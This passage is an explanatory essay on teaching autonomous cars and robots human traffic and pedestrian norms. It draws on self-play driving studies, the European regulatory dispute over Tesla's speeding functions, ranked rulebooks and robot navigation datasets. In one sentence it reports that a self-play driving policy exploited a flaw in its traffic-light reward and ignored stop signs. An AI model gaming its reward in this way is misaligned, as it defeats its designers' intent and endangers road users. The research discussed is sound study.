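Pulling a driving agent toward human behavior is useful because traffic law leaves many decisions to drivers. The law usually settles who has priority at a junction, but not how small a gap a driver may take or when to slow down and let someone merge. Drivers handle these situations through unwritten norms, and they signal their intentions with headlights, hand waves and the way their cars move. They also learn about the road by watching each other. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of a driver who sees the cars alongside brake and stop, and infers that a pedestrian may be crossing out of sight.

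A car that ignores these norms is hard to predict even if it obeys every law. If it edges forward at a junction and then waits, other drivers will hesitate, because people expect a car that edges forward to go. If it brakes for no visible reason, the drivers beside it may brake too, in case there is a pedestrian they can't see.

### How selfish is that driver?

Whether a driver makes room for a merging car depends partly on how much they care about other people. Psychologists describe this with social value orientation, an angle φ that sets how a person weighs their own gain against someone else's. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the formula:

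total value = cos φ × own gain + sin φ × other person's gain

An angle can describe how much people care about themselves relative to another person. At 0° they care only about themselves, at 45° they care about both equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), Schwarting and colleagues (2019) used this angle in a game-theoretic method for controlling an autonomous car and estimating what human drivers intend to do.

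A car could estimate a driver's angle from whether the driver slows down to let another merge. Suppose that slowing down lowers the driver's own reward by 2 and raises the merging driver's by 5. A selfish driver (0°) values slowing down at −2, while a considerate one (45°) values it at 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 5, or about 2.1. Under the earlier model of imperfect choice, with β = 1, the selfish driver slows down 12% of the time and the considerate one 89% of the time. If both kinds of driver are equally common, a driver who slows down has an 88% chance of being considerate.

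This helps a car predict one driver, but the angle is not a norm. A selfish person may make room because others would honk otherwise, and a generous person may not make room in a city where nobody does. The game-theoretic method also takes a lot of computing, because the car has to find plans that neither driver could improve by changing only their own.

### Three principles from a crossing game

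*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* looks for patterns across many people instead. Researchers at Tsinghua University had 96 adults play a game in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Both approached the same crossing point and could change only their speed. Each player started with 50 points, lost some while speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the pedestrian with −150 points and the vehicle with −100.

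The researchers sorted 3,456 games by the players' combined score and found three principles that distinguished good games from bad ones.

The first is outcome predictability. In good games, it soon became clear who would cross first. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability, p, of each of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), then calculated the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and 0.54 bits when their probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%. Entropy fell quickly in good games but stayed high until late in games that ended in a collision.

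Two players' values count as aligned when one presses on while the other gives way, so that their social value orientations add up to about 90°. The total is lower when both race ahead and higher when both hold back. However, the researchers calculated these angles from how far and how fast each player had moved, so a fast player counts as selfish regardless of why they moved fast. The measure therefore shows whether the players' movements fit together, but it is weak evidence of their values.

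The third principle, advantage awareness, means that the player with the advantage, often the one who started closer or faster, goes first. Vehicles also tended to go first from an even start, which the researchers attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. They therefore made the vehicle agent somewhat more assertive because it had less to lose. That matches what the players did, but few people would approve of a driver who was more assertive at a real crosswalk for that reason.

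The researchers then tested five language models by having them take over from a player for two seconds at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. Three of the models, when given only a description of the game, had a higher predicted risk of collision than people and were no more likely to cross first. When the prompt also included the three principles, the models' predicted risk fell below the human level, and they still crossed first about as often as people.

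Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate one under different prompts. Another 24 people played against these networks. When the prompt included the principles, the combined score was nearly four times as high as without them, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. But a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions first also raised the score, to about three and a half times what it was without the principles, so the score with the principles was only 12% higher than that.

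The reinforcement learning agents are weaker evidence for the principles. The agent trained on task reward alone ended training with a predicted collision risk of about 15%, compared with about 5% for the agent trained with the extra rewards. But the agent with the extra rewards also had twice the penalty for collision risk and a bonus for raising both players' expected scores, so the principles may not account for the whole difference. The researchers tested both agents only against other programs.

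Agents that imitated the human players did worse than the agents with the principles. Imitating only the best games was worse than imitating all of them, apparently because those games had no examples of recovering from a bad start. The researchers conclude that agents cannot learn the norms behind good coordination by imitation. Their principles came from human behavior too, but the researchers also had scores showing which games had gone well.

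### Practicing with copies, with a pull toward people

Real traffic is more complicated than a two-player game, and writing down principles for all of it would be hard. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) used recordings of human driving to keep a policy trained to maximize reward close to how people drive.

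The study started with 200 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo's sensor-carrying cars, about 30 minutes of driving in all. It used only the Waymo cars' movements as demonstrations, because the sensors located other vehicles less accurately. The agent therefore learned from the people who drove for Waymo rather than from a cross-section of local drivers.

Next, they trained a human reference policy to copy these demonstrations. Ten times a second, it chose one of 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. It matched at least 97% of the recorded actions, but the cars it controlled in new scenes reached their destinations only about half the time.

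The researchers then trained a new policy by self-play in a simulator, where it controlled every vehicle in a scene. Each vehicle received 1 point for reaching its destination and no other reward, and the simulator removed vehicles that crashed or left the road. Training also applied a small penalty, with a weight of 0.06, for departing from the reference policy.

This penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula in the previous section, so it mainly discourages the agent from dropping behaviors that people show. If a car drove exactly like people 95% of the time and did something no person would do the other 5%, the penalty would be only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 before weighting.

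Finally, Cornelisse and Vinitsky scored the policy on how safely it drove and how closely its driving resembled people's. Among copies of itself in the training scenes, it reached its destination 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time and left the road 3.5% of the time. The table shows the results for 10,000 new scenes, where the other vehicles were either copies of the policy or replays of recorded traffic.

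| Training | Other vehicles | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people only | Copies | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| Self-play only | Copies | 86% | 9% | 6% |
| Self-play with human reference | Copies | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| Copying people only | Replayed traffic | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Self-play only | Replayed traffic | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Self-play with human reference | Replayed traffic | 76% | 15% | 9% |

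The human data made little difference when the policy drove among copies of itself, but it cut collisions with replayed human traffic almost in half. In the training scenes, it also reduced the policy's average distance from the recorded human positions by about 60%. After watching 50 scenes, the researchers concluded that the policy collided less because it kept more distance from other vehicles and drove enough like people to anticipate their behavior better.

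Replayed drivers are a poor substitute for real ones because they never react to the car being tested. If that car slows down unexpectedly, a replayed car may drive into it from behind. The test also can't show whether people would find the tested car's behavior confusing or rude.

### How much human driving does it take?

*SPACeR* (2025) describes a similar method that uses a much larger model of human traffic as its reference. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how little human driving would be enough. They gave each policy about 63 years of simulated practice and varied only the amount of human data. This time, a policy lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road. An "at-fault" collision is one that the tested car caused.

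| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation without self-play | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

In scenes with replayed traffic, thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data added little. But the cars also left the road more often, so the share of trips without either failure stayed at about 97%.

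The clearest change with the human data was that the cars followed at a greater distance, avoided cutting in and gave way at intersections. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds without the data. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that people want to arrive on time, whereas a policy that discounts later rewards earns more reward by arriving as soon as possible. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without the data.

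The method still struggles when drivers have to coordinate closely. In the 200 hardest scenes, the cars trained with human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

### Learning to drive without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy without any recordings of human driving. The policy learned from 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world contained up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same neural network but with different, randomly chosen reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against traffic. Since no agent could see the others' weights, each had to learn to cope with every kind of driver.

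The agents learned complicated skills with practice. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. Early in training, only cars near the open lane got through, but after about 90 million km of practice, all the cars merged reliably. The agents also learned to take turns when merging, although they received no reward specifically for doing so. The finished policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, two of them based on recorded traffic. In Gigaflow itself, with settings that favored safety, agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

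Gigaflow used no human recordings, but the researchers still built in human norms by rewarding agents for staying aligned with their lane and penalizing them for running red lights and stop signs. The agents' turn-taking is better evidence that a norm can emerge on its own, though only a descriptive one, because no agent disapproved of those that pushed in.

The result may also be hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained with ideas from Gigaflow to drive the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The cars nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through test intersections without collisions, but the policy did worse than Gigaflow's on benchmarks. It exploited a flaw in the reward for stopping at traffic lights and ignored stop signs. It also relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, a natural risk when a policy practices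 with copies of itself.

Gigaflow is also weak evidence about how drivers should treat pedestrians because, as *SHRED* (2026) points out, its pedestrians follow the same equations of motion as its cars. *SHRED* trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, also without demonstrations, but gives each type its own way of moving and its own rewards.

### Which convention do people use here?

Self-play can evidently produce driving skill, at least in simulation, and conventions that help everyone, such as taking turns. But sometimes several conventions would work equally well. Suppose that in one city, oncoming drivers let the first left-turning car go when the light turns green, while in another, the turning car waits.

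| | Oncoming drivers let it turn | Oncoming drivers go first |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns | Traffic flows | Collision |
| The car waits | Everyone hesitates | Traffic flows |

Cars that practice only with copies of themselves could settle on either convention and do equally well. The reward would not favor the convention people use in the city where the cars will drive, and a test among copies would not reveal a wrong choice.

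A few observations of human drivers can be enough to tell which convention they follow. If 90% of drivers follow the local convention and the two conventions start out equally likely, seeing one driver follow it makes it 9 times as likely as the other. Seeing three in a row makes it 729 times as likely. This may be why half an hour of recordings helped so much, since the cars could already drive and only had to learn how people drive. Cornelisse and colleagues likewise describe the human data as steering the policy away from effective but alien ways of driving, though they say they do not fully understand how this works.

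A map can supply some conventions too. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left. In a simulation of Boston, it kept left and caused a head-on collision within four seconds. The researchers then had the policy practice among copies of itself on a map of Boston that showed the direction of traffic. This training encouraged it to stay close to its original behavior and used no recordings of Boston drivers. The cars moved to the right side of the road and reached their destinations.

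In the other direction, from Boston to Singapore, such practice raised the success rate from 42% to about 90%. The change in driving side was only a small part of the problem, because mirroring the map of Singapore raised the success rate only to 44%. Practice helped most with staying on unfamiliar roads.

A map doesn't show whether oncoming drivers will let someone turn, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps miss much of local driving culture. Their policy also succeeded less often among replayed human drivers than among copies of itself, perhaps because it relied on other cars to make room. To learn such conventions, a builder would have to record local drivers or ask them. The recordings would also include speeding and rolling stops, and a human reference policy would copy these along with the habit of letting someone turn.

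## When most drivers break the rule

Speeding is so common that almost any recording of human driving will contain it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for road safety, collected national measurements in *Reducing Speeding in Europe* (2019). Depending on the country, 35% to 75% of vehicles in free-flowing town traffic exceeded the 50 km/h limit, and 23% to 59% exceeded the limit on motorways.

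More drivers speed than approve of speeding. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2017 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, about half of American drivers admitted to driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month, but far fewer considered this acceptable. British police guidance generally recommends a penalty only from 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A builder deciding how fast a car should go could therefore get four different answers for the same road from the legal limit, what drivers do, what they approve of, and what police enforce.

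### The European dispute over Tesla's software

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had by then driven about 24 million km in the country without relevant incidents. A count of incidents would probably miss speeding that did not lead to a crash.

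The European version had two functions that could make the car exceed the speed limit. "Speed Offset" let the driver choose a margin of up to 50%, which would allow 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. "Contextual Max Speed" adjusted the car's speed to the surrounding traffic. Finland's regulator, Traficom, describes it as a fallback for when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

The Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The agency made the recommendation in an April 30 letter to the EU committee that will decide on approval for the whole bloc. It warned that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine both the law and the safety benefits that people expect from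 automation. Officials in Denmark and Estonia, which had already allowed the system, replied that the driver is responsible for obeying the law. Tesla takes the same position on the offset, InsideEVs reports.

Tesla also argues that its cars only keep up with other drivers. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for regulators, it asks for an exemption that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. Tesla took 708 random samples of its engineering cars driving above the detected limit in Europe. It left out the samples at low speeds and compared each of the remaining 680 with nearby traffic. The Tesla was faster than the median vehicle in only 12, or about 2%.

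This is good evidence that the cars did not drive much faster than the traffic around them. The study doesn't cover empty roads, because every sample had another vehicle nearby, and it did not test the offset that drivers set themselves. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for speed limits the system has got wrong, but the results would look the same if the system had the limit right and all the traffic was speeding.

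NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that independent researchers called the safety statistics Tesla gave RDW misleading marketing. RDW replied that it had checked Tesla's data and done more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

The most detailed outside test of the speeding problem came from Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, whose testers drove about 400 km with the system over three days in July. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the car had recognized the 30 km/h signs but often displayed the limit as 50. The car also tried to overtake cyclists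 on streets where this is illegal. However, the testers found it cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way when it didn't have to.

This weakens the reply that the driver is responsible. A driver who sets an offset of 20% has chosen to speed, but a driver who trusts a wrong number on the screen may not know the car is speeding. Drivers can still read the signs, and the law expects them to, but the display makes a mistake more likely.

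In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject both speed functions. Germany, however, offered to support approval if Tesla renamed the system and capped the offset at 10%, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Tesla then asked for these changes, and RDW approved them in early November, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. San Vicente (2026) adds in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

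As of early December, the EU has not decided whether to approve Tesla's assisted-driving system. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the draft agenda for the December 15 meeting mentions a possible vote for the first time. The European Commission still wants further safety changes first, according to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If they reject the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too.

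### Design, misreading or imitation?

A car can speed for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The driver sets a margin, or the car follows faster traffic | Cap or remove the function |
| Misreading | The car treats a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone | Improve the maps and the software that reads signs |
| Imitation | The car has the right limit but learned to drive from people who exceed it | Choose other demonstrators, or add a hard limit |

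With the offset, the car speeds by design. Johanna.be's result instead suggests that the car got the limit wrong, because 44 km/h is below the 50 km/h on the screen. The car recognized the signs, so the error probably arose later, when the software combined them with other information such as maps.

The November cap does little when the car misreads the speed limit. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, a 10% margin still allows 55 km/h, which is 83% over the real limit.

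Neither Tesla's study nor Johanna.be's test shows that the cars speed because they learned from people who speed. Tesla says its neural network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans," but it attributes the speeds in its own study to a separate function, which raises the car's maximum speed. Some of the human driving also comes from trained operators, who recorded about 3.1 million km in Europe for this purpose.

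A tester could check for imitation by setting the offset to zero, switching off the traffic-matching function and driving on an empty road with clear signs. If the screen shows the wrong limit, the car has misread it. If the car exceeds a correctly displayed limit, imitation is a plausible explanation, though an ordinary programming error could have the same effect.

In an earlier American case, Tesla clearly designed its cars to break the rule. In early 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of FSD could roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. According to the recall report that Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, a car did this only if it was travelling below 5.6 mph, it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

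Many drivers also roll through stop signs at quiet junctions, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. But it agreed to switch the function off after meeting with the regulator. American law requires a full stop regardless of how many drivers roll through, and software deliberately written to break this rule is easy to identify. A network that had learned to do the same from recordings would have no list of written conditions for a regulator to read.

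### Should a car keep up with traffic?

A car doing 50 km/h gets in the way when everyone else is doing 60. If the other cars are 50 m apart on a road with two lanes in each direction, one of them will catch up with the slower car every 18 seconds and have to brake or change lanes. Someone could make a mistake each time, and drivers may not expect a car to keep exactly to the limit. A columnist at Electrek argues that nobody wants a robot to drive like this.

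The classic evidence for this view is *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964), which compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes with normal speeds on the same American highways. Drivers near the average speed crashed least, and those driving much slower or faster crashed more. But many of the slow cars were slowing to turn, and the crash speeds were often estimates. When later researchers excluded turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

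Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997) found a different result for city driving in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*. They reconstructed the speeds of cars that crashed in Adelaide's 60 km/h zones and compared them with the speeds of cars that passed the same places without crashing. The risk of a crash that injured someone roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, so it was about four times as high at 70. Drivers below 60 had no clear increase in risk.

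Fast drivers may also be more reckless in other ways, so a careful machine at 70 km/h might be safer than a typical person at that speed. It would still need more room to stop than at a lower speed. Suppose a child steps into the road 13.3 m ahead of a car that needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car stops just in time from 30 km/h. From 44 km/h it covers 12.2 m before the brakes come on, and it hits the child at about 42 km/h.

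Tesla's comparison with the median speed of nearby vehicles also accounts only for the people in those vehicles, but a low limit on a residential street is there mainly to protect people outside them. A car that drives at 44 km/h with everyone else in a 30 km/h zone may not surprise other drivers, but it is still dangerous to the child.

Raising the speed of all traffic is also dangerous. *The Power Model of the Relationship between Speed and Road Safety* (Elvik, 2009) estimates that fatal crashes change with roughly the fourth power of average speed on rural roads and motorways, and with the power of 2.6 in towns. If traffic in a town went 10% faster, fatal crashes would rise by about 28%, since 1.1^2.6 ≈ 1.28. One car that keeps up with traffic barely changes the average speed, but a software feature that makes many cars do so could raise it.

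Machines that follow the majority can also keep a bad habit going. Suppose 60 of every 100 drivers on a road speed, and software then takes over for 30 of them, chosen at random from all 100.

| What the 30 automated cars do | Cars that speed | Median car |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the median speed | 72 of 100 | Speeds |
| Keep to the limit | 42 of 100 | Keeps to the limit |

In the first case, the machines adopt the majority's habit and enlarge the majority. In the second, the remaining 70 people drive as they did before, but most cars on the road now obey the law. Some people would probably slow down too, because they could not easily overtake on a road with one lane in each direction.

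The Swedish agency's worry about the law is therefore reasonable. Police can fine a person who speeds, and other drivers can disapprove, but when software speeds by design, every car with the same settings does it, and a regulator has agreed to it in advance. A yes vote could also make the exception permanent, because EU vehicle-approval law would then require the Commission to propose changing the UN rule from which Tesla wants exemptions.

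On balance, the evidence favors keeping to the speed limit in towns. The argument for matching traffic is stronger on a busy motorway, where there are no pedestrians and speed differences can be large. But European drivers already share motorways with heavy trucks that cannot legally go much faster than 90 km/h, and they manage because the trucks are predictable and mostly stay in the slow lane. An automated car could also drive predictably and stay in the slow lane. If a limit is so low that hardly anyone respects it, the road authority can raise it, which is better than letting each manufacturer decide how far to exceed it.

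Matching traffic may still be the best fallback when the car cannot determine the speed limit, as in Traficom's account. But the car would need a reliable way to detect when that happens. In Brussels, it showed the driver a definite limit that was wrong.

### The careful and competent driver

If common behavior is a poor standard, a regulator could ask how a good driver would behave. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers." The Act covers cars that drive themselves without supervision, so it would not apply to Tesla's current European system.

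The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the British law on careless driving, which finds drivers at fault if they fall below what people would expect of such a driver. The average driver would be a much weaker standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If nine in ten drivers follow the car ahead too closely, a competent and careful driver is among the one in ten who don't.

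Such a driver might still break a rule. The Act separately requires a self-driving vehicle to travel legally, which it defines as having an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offense. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police allow human drivers. They also asked whether the cars should ever mount the pavement, for example to let an ambulance through.

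A builder could apply the standard by choosing demonstrators who meet it, such as driving examiners, instead of recording whoever passes by. Tesla's use of trained operators is a step in this direction. But examiners may speed when nobody is testing them, so someone still has to check the recordings against the law. The standard is also hard to turn into a reward or a constraint, because courts judge case by case whether a driver met it, usually after something has gone wrong.

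### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose a more precise method, called a rulebook, which they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly the outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. The designers then rank the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

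Suppose there are three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, keep to the speed limit, and do not hold up other drivers. The limit is 50 km/h, and a vehicle is coming up from behind.

| Vehicle behind | Choice | Collisions | km/h over the limit | Seconds of delay to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impatient driver | Stay at 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| An impatient driver | Speed up to 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
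| A truck whose brakes have failed | Stay at 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A truck whose brakes have failed | Speed up to 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The car stays at 50 when the impatient driver is behind it, because obeying the speed limit ranks above avoiding a delay. It speeds up to keep the truck from hitting it, because avoiding a collision ranks above obeying the speed limit. The car breaks the law only for something more important, and anyone can look up what that was.

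With ranked rules, no delay can justify speeding. If penalties were added up instead, a long enough delay would outweigh the penalty for speeding, just as a long enough wait in the doorway sent the care robot between two people talking.

A strict ranking can go wrong in the opposite way. If the top rule counts even the smallest risk of a collision, the car should stay parked, since no amount of usefulness can outweigh that risk. Designers can avoid this by ignoring violations below some threshold, but then they have to pick the threshold.

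Designers can also leave two rules unranked. If one choice is worse on the first rule and the other is worse on the second, the rulebook may not settle which choice is better. This is honest where people don't agree on a ranking, and it lets different places rank the rules differently. Somebody still has to choose the ranking. If a manufacturer ranked "keep up with traffic" above "keep to the limit", its rulebook would be clear, but its car would speed.

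### Asking people to judge the driving

One way to check a ranking is to show people different ways of driving through the same situation and ask which they prefer. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) did this for 92 traffic scenarios, with multiple people comparing pairs of drives through each one. A program also scored how badly the car in each drive violated each of 14 driving rules written by experts.

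The researchers then tried to predict people's choices from those scores. They compared a rulebook, which experts had ranked by hand without seeing the answers, with models such as decision trees that learned from the answers. The 14 rules were enough to predict most choices. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate than the trained models, but its reasons were easier to follow. The disagreements also helped identify rules that needed changing and rules that were missing.

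This method records what people approve of instead of what they do. A driver who does 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone every morning may still prefer the car that does 30, especially when watching from the pavement. An agent trained on these judgments can therefore avoid the speeding it would learn from recordings of traffic.

They also have limits. The study covered a narrow range of driving, and watching a maneuver is different from sitting behind a slow car when late for work. Like the care home recordings, the crowd may not include the people with the most at stake, such as those who walk and cycle on a residential street in Brussels.

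## Learning how robots should move among pedestrians

Pedestrians have even fewer written rules than drivers. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACME* that roads have lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, but a corridor has none of these. A robot sharing a corridor with people needs rules for how close it may come to them, which side to pass on, whether it may cut between two people who are talking, and when to wait.

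A robot can also keep so far from people that it finds no acceptable path through a crowd, so it stops and gets in everyone's way. Engineers call this the "freezing robot problem." *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) compared an ordinary path planner with a model that had learned from pedestrians, using ten simulated encounters in which a robot had to get past two people in a hallway.

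| Method | Closest approach to a person | Average speed | Share of time with no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, 0.2 m margin | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Ordinary planner, 0.8 m margin | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |

The ordinary planner assumed that people would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The learned model did better because it expected them to make room too. But the two people's movements came from recordings in which they made room for another person, and they might make less room for a robot.

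### Learning from recorded pedestrians

Kretzschmar and colleagues used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that considers everyone's paths together. The computer learns feature weights as described earlier, but here they add up to a cost for each combination of paths. The features include travel time, acceleration, and closeness to walls and other people, and cheaper paths are more likely:

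P(paths) ∝ exp(−cost)

The model handles choices, such as whether to pass on the left or right, separately from the exact shape of the path, so it doesn't average the two sides into a path down the middle. Two more features record which side people pass on and how often someone walks through a group.

Suppose that cutting between two people who are talking carries a penalty of 4 for time and effort, and going around them carries a penalty of 5. With no extra penalty for splitting a group, the detour has a probability of e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴), or 27%. If the recorded pedestrians usually went around, the computer raises the extra penalty. When it reaches 3, the detour's probability is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or 88%. The robot always takes the most likely path, so it would then go around every time.

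The two training datasets were small. In one, four people spent an hour walking between newspaper articles in a room about 11 by 8 meters. They had to memorize the articles, which kept them from thinking about how they were walking. The other covered 12 minutes of pedestrian movement at a hotel entrance.

Ten people then watched animations and guessed whether each showed paths from real pedestrians or from a program. They judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the learned model's paths and 35% of the paths from an older model that treats pedestrians like particles that repel each other.

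The learned model evidently captures how people walk. Kretzschmar and colleagues also tried it on a robotic wheelchair, which changed its plan when a pedestrian insisted on passing on the side the wheelchair had chosen. But they did not ask pedestrians what they thought of the wheelchair or report a separate test of whether it avoided splitting groups.

### Setting the convention by hand

Some norms are simple enough for a designer to write down. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but easy to specify what they should not do. They trained simulated agents to reach their goals quickly without colliding, and at first gave them no rule about which side to pass on.

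The agents developed conventions anyway. When two met head-on, they passed on the right 90% of the time. But they tended to overtake on the right, whereas people who keep right usually overtake on the left. As with cars trained by self-play, the conventions that agents develop with copies of themselves may differ from the ones people use.

Chen and colleagues then added a small penalty for being on the wrong side. For example, an agent lost reward while an oncoming agent was 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to its right. In two-agent tests, the agents now passed on the right 98% of the time and overtook on the left 83% of the time. Mirroring the penalty produced agents that kept left just as reliably. The average delay per trip rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds. The designer doesn't have to define the penalty zone precisely, because shrinking it by 30% slowed training but had little effect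 on the final behavior.

A robot with the keep-right policy then made ten trips through a busy university building at walking speed. About ten people a minute came within 2 m of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. Chen and colleagues say the robot "generally respected social norms," but they give no count of violations and no ratings from the people it passed.

This is probably all a builder needs to decide which side a robot should pass people on. It is less suitable for personal distance, because the right distance depends on crowding, corridor width and which way people are facing.

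### Steering robots and wearing helmets

Researchers have collected demonstrations of norms that are harder to write down. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, had four people steer two robots by joystick around a university campus in Austin, Texas. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, collected the MuSoHu dataset from people who walked around the Washington area wearing a helmet fitted with a laser scanner and cameras. Marpally and colleagues' ACME dataset comes from teams in five countries, who steered robots by remote control or guided them by hand like suitcases.

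| Dataset | Demonstrators | Amount | Times they passed people in conversation | Times they crossed a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | 4 people steering robots | 8.7 hours, 40 km | 38 | 6 |
| MuSoHu | 13 people wearing a helmet | About 20 hours, 100 km | 94 | 50 |
| ACME | Teams with robots at 8 sites | 29 hours | 1,854 | 328 |

Both collection methods have a weakness. In SCAND the operator walked about 2 m behind the robot, so pedestrians may have been reacting to the operator. In MuSoHu they were reacting to a person in a helmet, who could also sidestep in ways that a wheeled robot cannot. Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy on ten MuSoHu recordings and ran it on two robots, but they showed only that the robots avoided obstacles.

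Karnan and colleagues had 14 people rate a robot that had learned from SCAND. It averaged 4.39 out of 5 for being considerate, compared with 2.86 for a robot with an ordinary planner. The test covered just two simple situations, in which a person either stood in the robot's way or walked toward it.

Recordings also don't show why someone moved as they did. A person who slows down may be making way for someone or looking in a shop window. *MUSON* (2025) tries to address this by adding labeled actions and expert-checked reasons to scenes from MuSoHu.

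### How often manners make a difference

Most walking may require no manners beyond avoiding collisions. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, tested this by comparing ordinary planners with SCAND's demonstrators. At each moment, they set the planner's goal 10 m further along the demonstrator's path and let it plan its own route there. They then measured the largest gap between the two paths.

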